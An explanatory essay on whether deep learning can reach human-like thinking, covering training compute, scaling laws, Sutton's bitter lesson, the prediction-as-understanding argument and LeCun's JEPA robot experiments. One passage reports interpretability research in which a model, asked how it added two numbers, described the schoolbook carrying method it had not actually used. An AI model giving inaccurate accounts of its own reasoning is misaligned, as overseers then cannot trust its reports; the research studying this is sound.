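# Deep Learning as a Route to Human-Like Machine Thinking: Training Cost and the Limits of Scaling

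## Deep networks, how they are trained, and what counts as human-like thinking

Deep learning is a method in artificial intelligence by which a computer program learns an ability from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. The program is an artificial neural network, made up of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network produces the right outputs. These networks recognise speech and pictures, write prose and computer code, and solve mathematical problems. Some researchers believe that deep learning will produce machines that think as people do, given more layers, data and computing power. Others argue that it lacks something human thought depends on, or that training will become too expensive and too slow before machines can think this way.

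### What a network computes

*Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, traces the idea of deep networks to the observation that human intelligence arises from large numbers of fairly simple nerve cells, which learn by changing the strength of their connections.

An artificial neuron is far simpler than a nerve cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and a constant of zero, the neuron's output is 0.7. If the second weight is changed to −0.5, the output drops to 0. Training changes only the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

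A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs. Its outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in sequence. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) defines depth more exactly as the number of levels of non-linear operations that build on one another. Without non-linearity, a hundred layers reduce algebraically to one. In Bengio's example of a network processing a photograph, early layers pick out edges, later ones combine the edges into local shapes and the shapes into parts of objects, and the last ones respond to a category as abstract as "man". The primate visual system appears to work in similar stages. Bengio and colleagues point out that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, so a larger number of parameters does not explain the whole benefit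 of depth. Until 2006, though, researchers seldom got networks with more than two or three levels to train well.

Gradient descent trains a network by starting from random parameters and making a very large number of small corrections. The smallest possible network has a single weight w and predicts y = w × x. If w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 1.44.

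A real network can have billions of weights, so changing each one separately to see how the error responds would take far too long. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass. The computer works out how the error depends on the last layer's output, then uses the chain rule of calculus to carry that dependence back one layer at a time, calculating the slope for every weight along the way. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch of examples.

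Most of today's language models use a design called the transformer. It represents text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions. It computes a "query" for each position, compares it with a "key" for each of the others, and rescales the match scores to add up to 1. These scores are then used as weights to average the information from those positions. An ordinary block of neurons then processes the result. In translation, for example, the position about to produce a word can take most of its information from the matching words of the original, wherever they are in the sentence. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, has 126 of these layers.

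Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, gives such a network a single task, which is to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a piece of text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is the average prediction error per token, and its unit is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, and blind guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens costs 10.8. (How far the loss falls as computation grows is the subject of the scaling laws.)

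In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and a checker or another program scores the attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to train models that write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

### Where the cost comes from

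During training every token goes through the network forwards, and the error comes back through it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this into a rule of thumb. Going forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Going back costs about twice as much, because at each layer the computer needs the slopes for the weights and also the slopes for the layer's inputs, without which it could not continue to the layer before. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

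C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The rule is approximate but close to more detailed counts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added up the operations component by component for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's. Researchers still use the factor of 6, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026).

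The main model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, Chinchilla, makes a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, and it read 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Training time depends on the speed the chips sustain in a real run. When Meta's engineers trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, each chip sustained about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 41% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, one chip would need almost 47 years to finish the Chinchilla calculation. A thousand chips would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and finish in about 1.47 million seconds, or 17 days.

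A run from the same period is comparable. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes the developers of the first LLaMA, who trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days. They used 2,048 chips, twice as many as in the example, but of an older type that ran at little more than a third of the speed.

A developer can shorten a training run by using more chips. Two thousand chips would do the Chinchilla calculation in eight and a half days, if they kept up their speed. The run would still take roughly 408,000 chip-hours, which somebody has to pay for. Compute scales with the product of model size and training data, so doubling both quadruples it. In 2024, the largest version of Llama 3 had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 65 times the Chinchilla figure. At the measured speed, that comes to about 67 days on all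 16,384 chips, and budgets have grown since then.

The rule needs adjusting for newer systems. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for these N means the parameters active for that token, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it. The rule also leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare positions in a text, which matters more for long texts. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, this adds about 4% for a model of Llama 3's width with passages of 8,192 tokens, but about 67% with passages of 131,072.

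Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts about 10 operations per parameter for every token of an attempt: 2 for the forward pass that generates it, 2 for a forward pass through a reference model, and the usual 6 for the update. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token. Developers call this inference compute, and a model that writes a long chain of thought uses a lot of it.

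### Four meanings of human-like thinking

Whether this much computation can produce human-like thinking depends on what the phrase means, and people who argue about it often mean different things. They may mean that a system matches human results, matches the breadth of human abilities, learns as efficiently as people, or reasons by similar internal steps, and a system can do any one of these without the others.

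In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI's results showed broad intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They grade the evidence in three tiers, as Johnson of UC San Diego explains: ordinary literacy and conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level work in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few humans make. They judged that leading language models had already met the first two. Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that doing well on them does not amount to general intelligence.

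Benchmark and contest scores are the right evidence for whether a machine matches human results, as long as the test questions were not in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's lead over an older model on some language tests might be partly an artefact, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test passages. If there was no such overlap, the score settles whether the machine matches human results on that task, regardless of how it reached its answers or how much training text it needed.

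Measuring breadth requires scores across many abilities, with weaknesses counting as much as strengths. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

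Those scores are more than a year old, and several generations of models have come out since. The uneven profile still matters because an average can hide it. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90% overall, but it might be unable to remember what happened last week. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since proposed their own framework, which also has ten faculties and measures them against human abilities.

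A network's score at the end of training cannot show how efficiently it learned. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, granted that deep networks already equalled people at some games and at recognising objects, but argued that the networks reached that level in a different way from people. In their view, a machine that learned like a person would build causal models of the world, ground its learning in intuitive physics and psychology, and recombine what it knew to learn new tasks quickly. Bengio and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2021, using the example of driving, which people learn in a few hours of practice by building on what they already know about the world.

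To compare how efficiently machines and humans learn, we need a learning curve for each, showing how well the learner does after a given number of examples. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to treat intelligence as efficiency in learning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that this assumes a constant rate of learning. A student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, so which of two students is more efficient depends on when we measure them. This is a good reason to compare whole curves instead of single numbers, but hardly a reason to drop Chollet's idea.

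Efficiency is also the meaning of "human-like" most closely tied to training cost. In the formula, cost is proportional to the number of tokens D, so a network of the same size that learned as much from a tenth of the text would cost a tenth as much to train. Someone who cares only about results can ask whether they justify a large training bill, but for someone who means learning as people learn, the large bill is itself evidence that the machine falls short.

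Similarity in internal steps is the hardest to establish. One approach is to compare effort, measured by response time in people and length of reasoning in models. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that a team at MIT led by Evelina Fedorenko gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, and that the models produced longer chains of thought on the problems that took people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares 120 people with seven reasoning models on 160 small puzzles, in which they chose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. After controlling for text length, the correlation between human response time and the length of the model's reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven models. Errors also overlapped, with people getting 82.5% right on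 the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it missed.

This is good evidence that the same problems are hard for people and models, but weaker evidence that both solve them in the same way, since two sorting programs that use quite different methods will both slow down on a longer list. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, also showed a correlation (0.20), and the study found no reliable difference between it and its reasoning counterpart, R1.

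The more direct approach is to examine and alter the network's internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives evidence both for and against human-like thinking. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's model Claude first activated an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A person might well take the same middle step. To add 36 and 59, however, Claude ran two calculations in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which suggests that a model's own account of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

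Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes an unusual method of calculation in a small version of Llama. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It stores each number as a set of positions on circles that track the number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by shifting those positions, which changed the month, although they had to push the signals to many times their natural strength. A person would give the same answer, so a test that checks only answers would not reveal the unusual method.

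## The case that deep networks and enough computing are sufficient

The belief that layered networks could reach human-level thinking predates the networks that made it popular. Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued for it in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, when most of their colleagues preferred other methods. Richard Sutton later added an argument from the history of AI research, and the rise of language models led to another, about prediction.

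### Abstractions that nobody can write down

Bengio and LeCun used the term "AI-set" for the tasks that an intelligent agent must be able to learn, such as seeing, hearing, planning and using language. They described three attitudes to it among researchers. "Defeatism" means designing a separate solution by hand for each task, which brings quick results but would take overwhelming labour to cover the whole set. "Denial" means trusting one generic method because it can, in theory, fit any data. "Optimism" means looking for a learning method that covers as many of the tasks as possible with as little hand-made knowledge as possible. Bengio and LeCun were optimists and called human and animal brains "a working proof of the feasibility of AI".

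They object to hand-design partly because there are too many concepts to define. Bengio argued in 2009 that the set of all pictures showing a man is too irregular for anyone to define in terms of pixels, and that an intelligent machine would need a great many such concepts. In slides for a summer school, Bengio (2007) wrote, "Abstractions MUST be LEARNT, can't spoon-feed all of them". Layers make the learning easier because concepts share parts, so a detector for edges or limbs that helps to recognise a man also helps with many other categories. Bengio also hoped that learning algorithms would use the text and images on the web to transfer human knowledge into machines, which is roughly what pretraining now does.

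No learning method works well on every conceivable problem, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Bengio and LeCun accepted this, which means that every learner has to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. They hoped that a few simple preferences would suit the physical world, and gave the wiring of the optic nerve as an example. Listing where each of a million fibres should go would take about 18 million bits. In the actual wiring, fibres that start next to each other end next to each other, a rule that fits in a sentence.

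They supported the argument with photographs of 50 toys in five categories. Each method trained on half the toys and was tested on the other half, shown from many angles, in varied lighting and against cluttered backgrounds. A support vector machine, a popular shallow method, keeps some of the training pictures as templates and measures how closely a new picture matches each one. It got 43.3% of the test pictures wrong. A six-layer convolutional network, which looks for the same small features everywhere in a picture, got 7.2% wrong after about half as much training time.

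That comparison overstates the benefit of depth, because the convolutional network also had some built-in knowledge of how pictures work. Bengio and LeCun's figures for handwritten digits allow a fairer comparison, between methods that would have done just as well with the pixels scrambled. A deep network that was first trained one layer at a time had an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 1.4% for the support vector machine. Depth still helped, but the gain was smaller than in the earlier comparison and the task was easier.

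Deep networks also needed less additional computation as the number of training examples increased, an advantage that mattered more as datasets grew. The computation needed to train a support vector machine rose at least with the square of the number of examples. Bengio wanted methods whose training time rises roughly in proportion to the number of examples. For a network of fixed size N, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D meets this goal because computation C rises in proportion to the amount of data D.

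### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to computation becoming exponentially cheaper. Researchers who plan around today's computers build human knowledge into their systems to get better results. This works for a while, until others overtake them with simpler methods and far more computing power.

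Two of Sutton's four cases are chess and Go. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later. Programmers had tried very hard to avoid search by using special features of the game, but this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched effectively at scale. The successful Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

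In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to search images for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features, but deep networks have since replaced these methods.

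These cases support deep learning to different degrees. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so chess is evidence only for computing power. In vision, Sutton notes that modern networks keep the notion of convolution and certain invariances. These are human knowledge too, so the vision case supports building in less of it rather than none. Sutton also picked prominent victories and did not count the general methods that failed.

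The essay is open about resting on "historical observations". As an induction it is strong, since the same thing happened in four quite different fields. But it concerns which methods win, and a method can beat its rivals without getting all the way to human thinking. It also gives no reason to expect that machines will think by human steps, because Sutton's advice is to stop building in how we believe we think. (Sutton has since criticised language models as the wrong kind of learner.)

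### Why predicting text might require understanding

Neither argument explains why a network that only predicts text should learn to think. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known answer in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. People's thoughts, feelings and circumstances shape what they write, so a network that keeps improving its predictions will eventually have to model those causes. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, recount Sutskever's example of a detective story. To predict how it ends, a reader has to work through the story's particular facts, lies and motives rather than guess a stock culprit such as the butler.

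Patel asked whether such a network could do more than copy people. Sutskever thought it could, because a network that has learned how people's traits shape their behaviour could extrapolate to how someone with more insight than anyone in its data would behave. Another reason to think so is that some text is harder to predict than to write. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a reader who has seen only the product must factor it to predict the primes.

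The prediction argument is often made in terms of compression, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in less space. The two are linked by arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains with the word "AIXI". The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that part among the possible second letters, and I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the coder writes down a binary number that identifies the final interval. A recipient with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the word.

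More likely text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer binary digits to identify. A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the code, and a token with a probability of 0.25 adds 2 bits. This is the pretraining loss in a different unit, so the loss of 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 is equivalent to 2 bits. Lowering the loss therefore also makes the model a better compressor.

Delétang and colleagues found that skill at compressing text carries over to other kinds of data. Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. These figures leave out the size of the model. The smallest Llama 2 model compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but adding the model's parameters brought the total to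 14 times the original file. The model's size matters less for huge training sets. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its training text ran to several thousand gigabytes, so it cannot have stored most of that text word for word.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a next-token predictor and a compressor that keeps texts in alphabetical order are interchangeable, with an average difference of at most 2 bits for a whole text. For compressors in general, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that they do. For example, if a text gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, a compressor can store the primes and recompute the product, even if no efficient program can predict the primes from the product.

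The proof covers only prediction and compression, and leaves open whether either amounts to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression does not. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the tables by copying them in shorthand, but nobody would have understood the planets any better. On their account, understanding makes compression possible, because we need not store what we can predict. The case for deep networks depends on the reverse, that enough compression brings understanding. A defender can reply that shorthand soon reaches its limit, and that shrinking the tables much further requires finding the laws.

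Some evidence supports the reverse claim. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared how well language models compress text with how they score on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the relationship was strong and nearly linear. This correlation doesn't establish that better compression causes higher scores, because developers who train better predictors tend to improve other things as well.

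Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, stated the current version of this view in an essay OpenAI published in November 2026. He describes modern AI as a set of techniques for harnessing intelligence that comes from one much simpler process: training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. As the loss of OpenAI's models fell, they began to write coherent paragraphs, then to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, then to make good use of a chain of thought, and in 2026 to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. This makes the record more impressive, but it also means that the theory is now being used to explain abilities it did not predict.

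In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed" and its intelligence as not directly comparable to human intelligence. On this view, what matters in practice is whether a system surpasses people in enough abilities.

### Four premises and what would refute them

For all this to show that deep networks and enough computing are sufficient, four things have to be true:

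1. Layered computation can produce thought.
2. Networks of a practical size can represent that computation.
3. Training can find it at a cost that somebody can pay.
4. Predicting what people write demands it.

The brain is the main evidence that layered computation can produce thought. Bengio estimates that the visual system alone has 5 to 10 levels. But the brain proves only that a physical system can think. Calling what its cells do "computation" is an assumption, though most AI researchers share it. Refuting it would require showing that human thinking depends on a process that no computer can imitate closely enough, and nobody has shown this.

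The strongest mathematical support for this case concerns what networks can represent. Theorems show that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, but Bengio and LeCun point out that these theorems do not establish how large the network must be. A proof that some task people manage needs an impossibly large network, or more sequential steps than the network can perform, would refute the case. Theorems on depth prove such limits for certain artificial functions, but Bengio acknowledged that they do not prove them for the tasks of intelligence.

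Whether training can find the right network is a matter for experiment. When the convolutional network won the contest with the toys, there was no useful mathematical guarantee that it would generalise to new objects. Nearly two decades later, Pachocki writes that there is still no satisfactory theory of generalisation. People are confident that training can find the right network because larger training runs have kept working. Like Sutton's argument, this is an induction from past success. The induction would fail if abilities levelled off while computing power kept growing, or if the next improvement cost more than anyone would pay.

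By November 2025, Sutskever had come to doubt that scaling alone would be enough. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. OpenAI's mathematical results the following year count against pessimism about deep learning, but they do not show whether scaling alone is enough, because Pachocki credits the improvement in loss to long-term research as well as to computing power.

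The claim that prediction demands thought would fail if a model's predictions kept improving while its reasoning did not. This is hard to test because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose a detective novel has eight equally likely suspects and 100,000 tokens. A model that solves the case lowers its loss by 2.08 nats on the token that names the culprit, but by only 0.00002 nats on average over the book. So a large gain in understanding can lower the loss only slightly, and Pachocki expects this to happen more as the loss nears its floor. But a network can also lower its loss for a long time by learning easier things. A perfect predictor would have to solve the case, but the argument does not establish how close to perfect a real network must come before it does.

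A model's abilities can also improve while its prediction loss hardly changes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although the later model was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Pachocki thinks this training draws out abilities that the pretrained model already has. If it creates new abilities instead, then prediction alone is not sufficient, though deep learning may still be.

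## The case that human-like thinking needs a different learning system

Three people who helped make the case for scale now think that today's language models lack something. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun, who defended deep networks with Bengio in 2007, calls large language models a dead end. Sutton thinks they learn from the wrong kind of experience, and Sutskever thinks they generalise much worse than people. Marcus, a psychologist, has called for symbols and built-in structure since the early years of the deep learning boom. All four would keep neural networks, but they disagree with developers about how to train them and what else belongs in the system.

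### Predicting an abstract state instead of raw data

LeCun's objection concerns what a network has to predict. A language model can give a probability to every token that might come next, because its vocabulary is a finite list. A small video frame of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 colour values, and nobody can list all the frames that might follow it. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues called the problem of representing those possibilities essentially unsolved. Much of a video is also unpredictable, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, but a network that must predict every pixel has to try to predict these details too. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to pursue an alternative, accepts that this kind of prediction has been astonishingly successful for language but says it works badly on data from cameras and other sensors.

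The alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which serve as an abstract description of the scene.
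3. A predictor network takes these lists, together with the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the lists that belong there.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers. Training then reduces the difference between the answers and the predictions.

This procedure doesn't reconstruct pixels, so the encoder can leave out details. Suppose a leaf blows left or right with equal probability and the encoder records this as −1 or +1. Any guess between the two is wrong by 1 on average. If the encoder stops recording the leaf, that error disappears. The path of a thrown ball is predictable, so recording it adds little error.

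The same shortcut ruins the method if taken too far. If an encoder gave an identical list for every video, every prediction would be perfect but the list would describe nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by making the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first and sending corrections only through the side that makes the prediction.

To plan, the system must also predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Seven numbers describe each action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. A person then supplies a photograph of the goal. The planner samples hundreds of random actions, predicts the abstract state that each would lead to, and scores each action by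 how close that state is to the abstract state of the goal. It samples new actions near the best ones, repeats this ten times, and carries out the action with the best score. Then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

### What the robots could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recordings of people controlling robots. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory, and the success rates below are averages across the two.

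| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A second comparison, with Nvidia's video-generating model Cosmos, bears more directly on LeCun's claim. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to the same robot data and gave it the same kind of planner. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since Cosmos had different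 pretraining and its developers had not set it up for robot control, but a 150-fold difference in speed is hard to attribute to tuning.

The researchers also gave the robots a lot of help. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of moves. People had therefore already broken the task into steps, which is a large part of planning.

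Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *RoboJEPA*. Their system, also from Meta, gets a single photograph of the final state. Its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing. π0.5, a rival system that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking up and placing but never at lifting.

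RoboJEPA also shows that LeCun's approach still depends on scaling. Its prediction error fell smoothly as training compute rose, and a curve that Zholus and colleagues fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the larger ones well. In simulation, the models could move the arm to a target after about 10^20 FLOP of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10^22. Scale was not enough by itself, though. When the models had practised predicting only two steps ahead, smaller ones often beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. The larger models did better than the smaller ones after Zholus and colleagues trained them to predict ten steps ahead.

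The largest of these training runs used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute and one four-hundredth of Llama 3's, so nobody has yet tested a JEPA at the scale of a leading language model. More compute alone would probably help little, because the fitted curve shows the largest models close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training method.

### What AMI Labs has published

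LeCun launched AMI Labs in Paris in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. IBM reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion. It has no product. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a research and building phase, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

Its most substantial publication so far, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), deals with the need for people to supply the intermediate steps. It stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts in its own abstract space and takes steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down, until the bottom level chooses actual movements. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a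 maze, it succeeded in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three. Three levels also used less computation for planning. The higher levels kept track of the robot's location but not the position of its legs, although no one had specified this.

Both parts of the design contributed. A planner that divided time in the same way but used one abstract space for all levels reached a little over half that success rate. The benefit also depended on the task. A three-level planner did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train its levels properly.

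*H-JEPA* reports that the basic method scored zero on recordings of real robots in many different rooms. The room stays the same within a recording, which makes it the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the robot. The researchers fixed this by adding a training term that requires each pair of successive states to reveal the action connecting them. This is a problem for the original argument that the network should keep what is predictable and ignore the rest. What is predictable can differ from what matters, and here people had to add a term to make the network keep what mattered. With the fix, planning at two levels worked better than planning at one, but Zhang and colleagues scored the plans against recorded human movements and ran none of them on a physical robot.

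LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who also worked on *H-JEPA*, followed on 29 October with a study of language models. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* that they claim a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if they are right, this doesn't show whether the small model can do anything with its picture that the large one cannot.

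There are two good replies to LeCun. The first is that his objection is much weaker for text than for video. People leave out details like individual leaves and blades of grass when they write, so a network that predicts words works with abstractions from the start. Mathematics and programming have hardly any irrelevant detail. The second reply comes from researchers who agree that machines need a world model but think it should still produce pictures. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal state and then reconstructs the video, so that people can check the prediction against what happens, as WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains. People can't check a JEPA's predictions this way unless someone trains a separate decoder for it.

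AMI Labs hopes the same method will extend from moving cups to abstract planning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of an office worker who breaks a goal, such as entering a new market, into steps and then breaks those into smaller steps. Nobody has shown a JEPA doing this kind of planning, which language models already do, though unreliably.

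### Learning from consequences

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected to the source of a language model's training signal. He argued that the model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. It has no goal in the outside world, and it does not adjust when events prove it wrong. Animals, by contrast, learn by acting and seeing what follows. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

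The alternative is reinforcement learning that never stops. One of its basic methods, temporal difference learning, adjusts an earlier estimate towards a later one. Suppose a Go program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% one move later. It might raise the first estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 52%. The program can therefore learn from each move without waiting for the end of the game. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later found the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system, as Transformer recounts. That finding and the Go programs that learned their own value function are the best evidence for Sutton's position.

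Patel replied that imitation and experience work together. Without imitation, a network starts with random parameters, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has about one chance in 10^47 of producing a particular ten-token answer. In practice it would never earn a reward to learn from. Pretraining on human text raises the odds enough for some attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. This is now standard practice, so Sutton's description fits pretraining much better than the finished systems. The systems that learn most successfully from their own attempts at mathematics and programming all began by imitating human text.

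Two parts of the objection still hold. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and a proof or a program is much easier to score than a business plan or a friendship. Learning also stops once developers freeze the model's parameters before release. A person who makes a mistake at work on Monday may do better on Tuesday, but a language model can do so only if someone puts a note about the mistake into its prompt.

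### Generalising from less

Sutskever's position is the hardest of the four to pin down. In a November 2025 interview quoted by Transformer, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His reason was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. The second will probably have the better career, and today's models are a more extreme version of the first. This would explain how a model can excel in a contest but, when asked to fix a bug in ordinary code, introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

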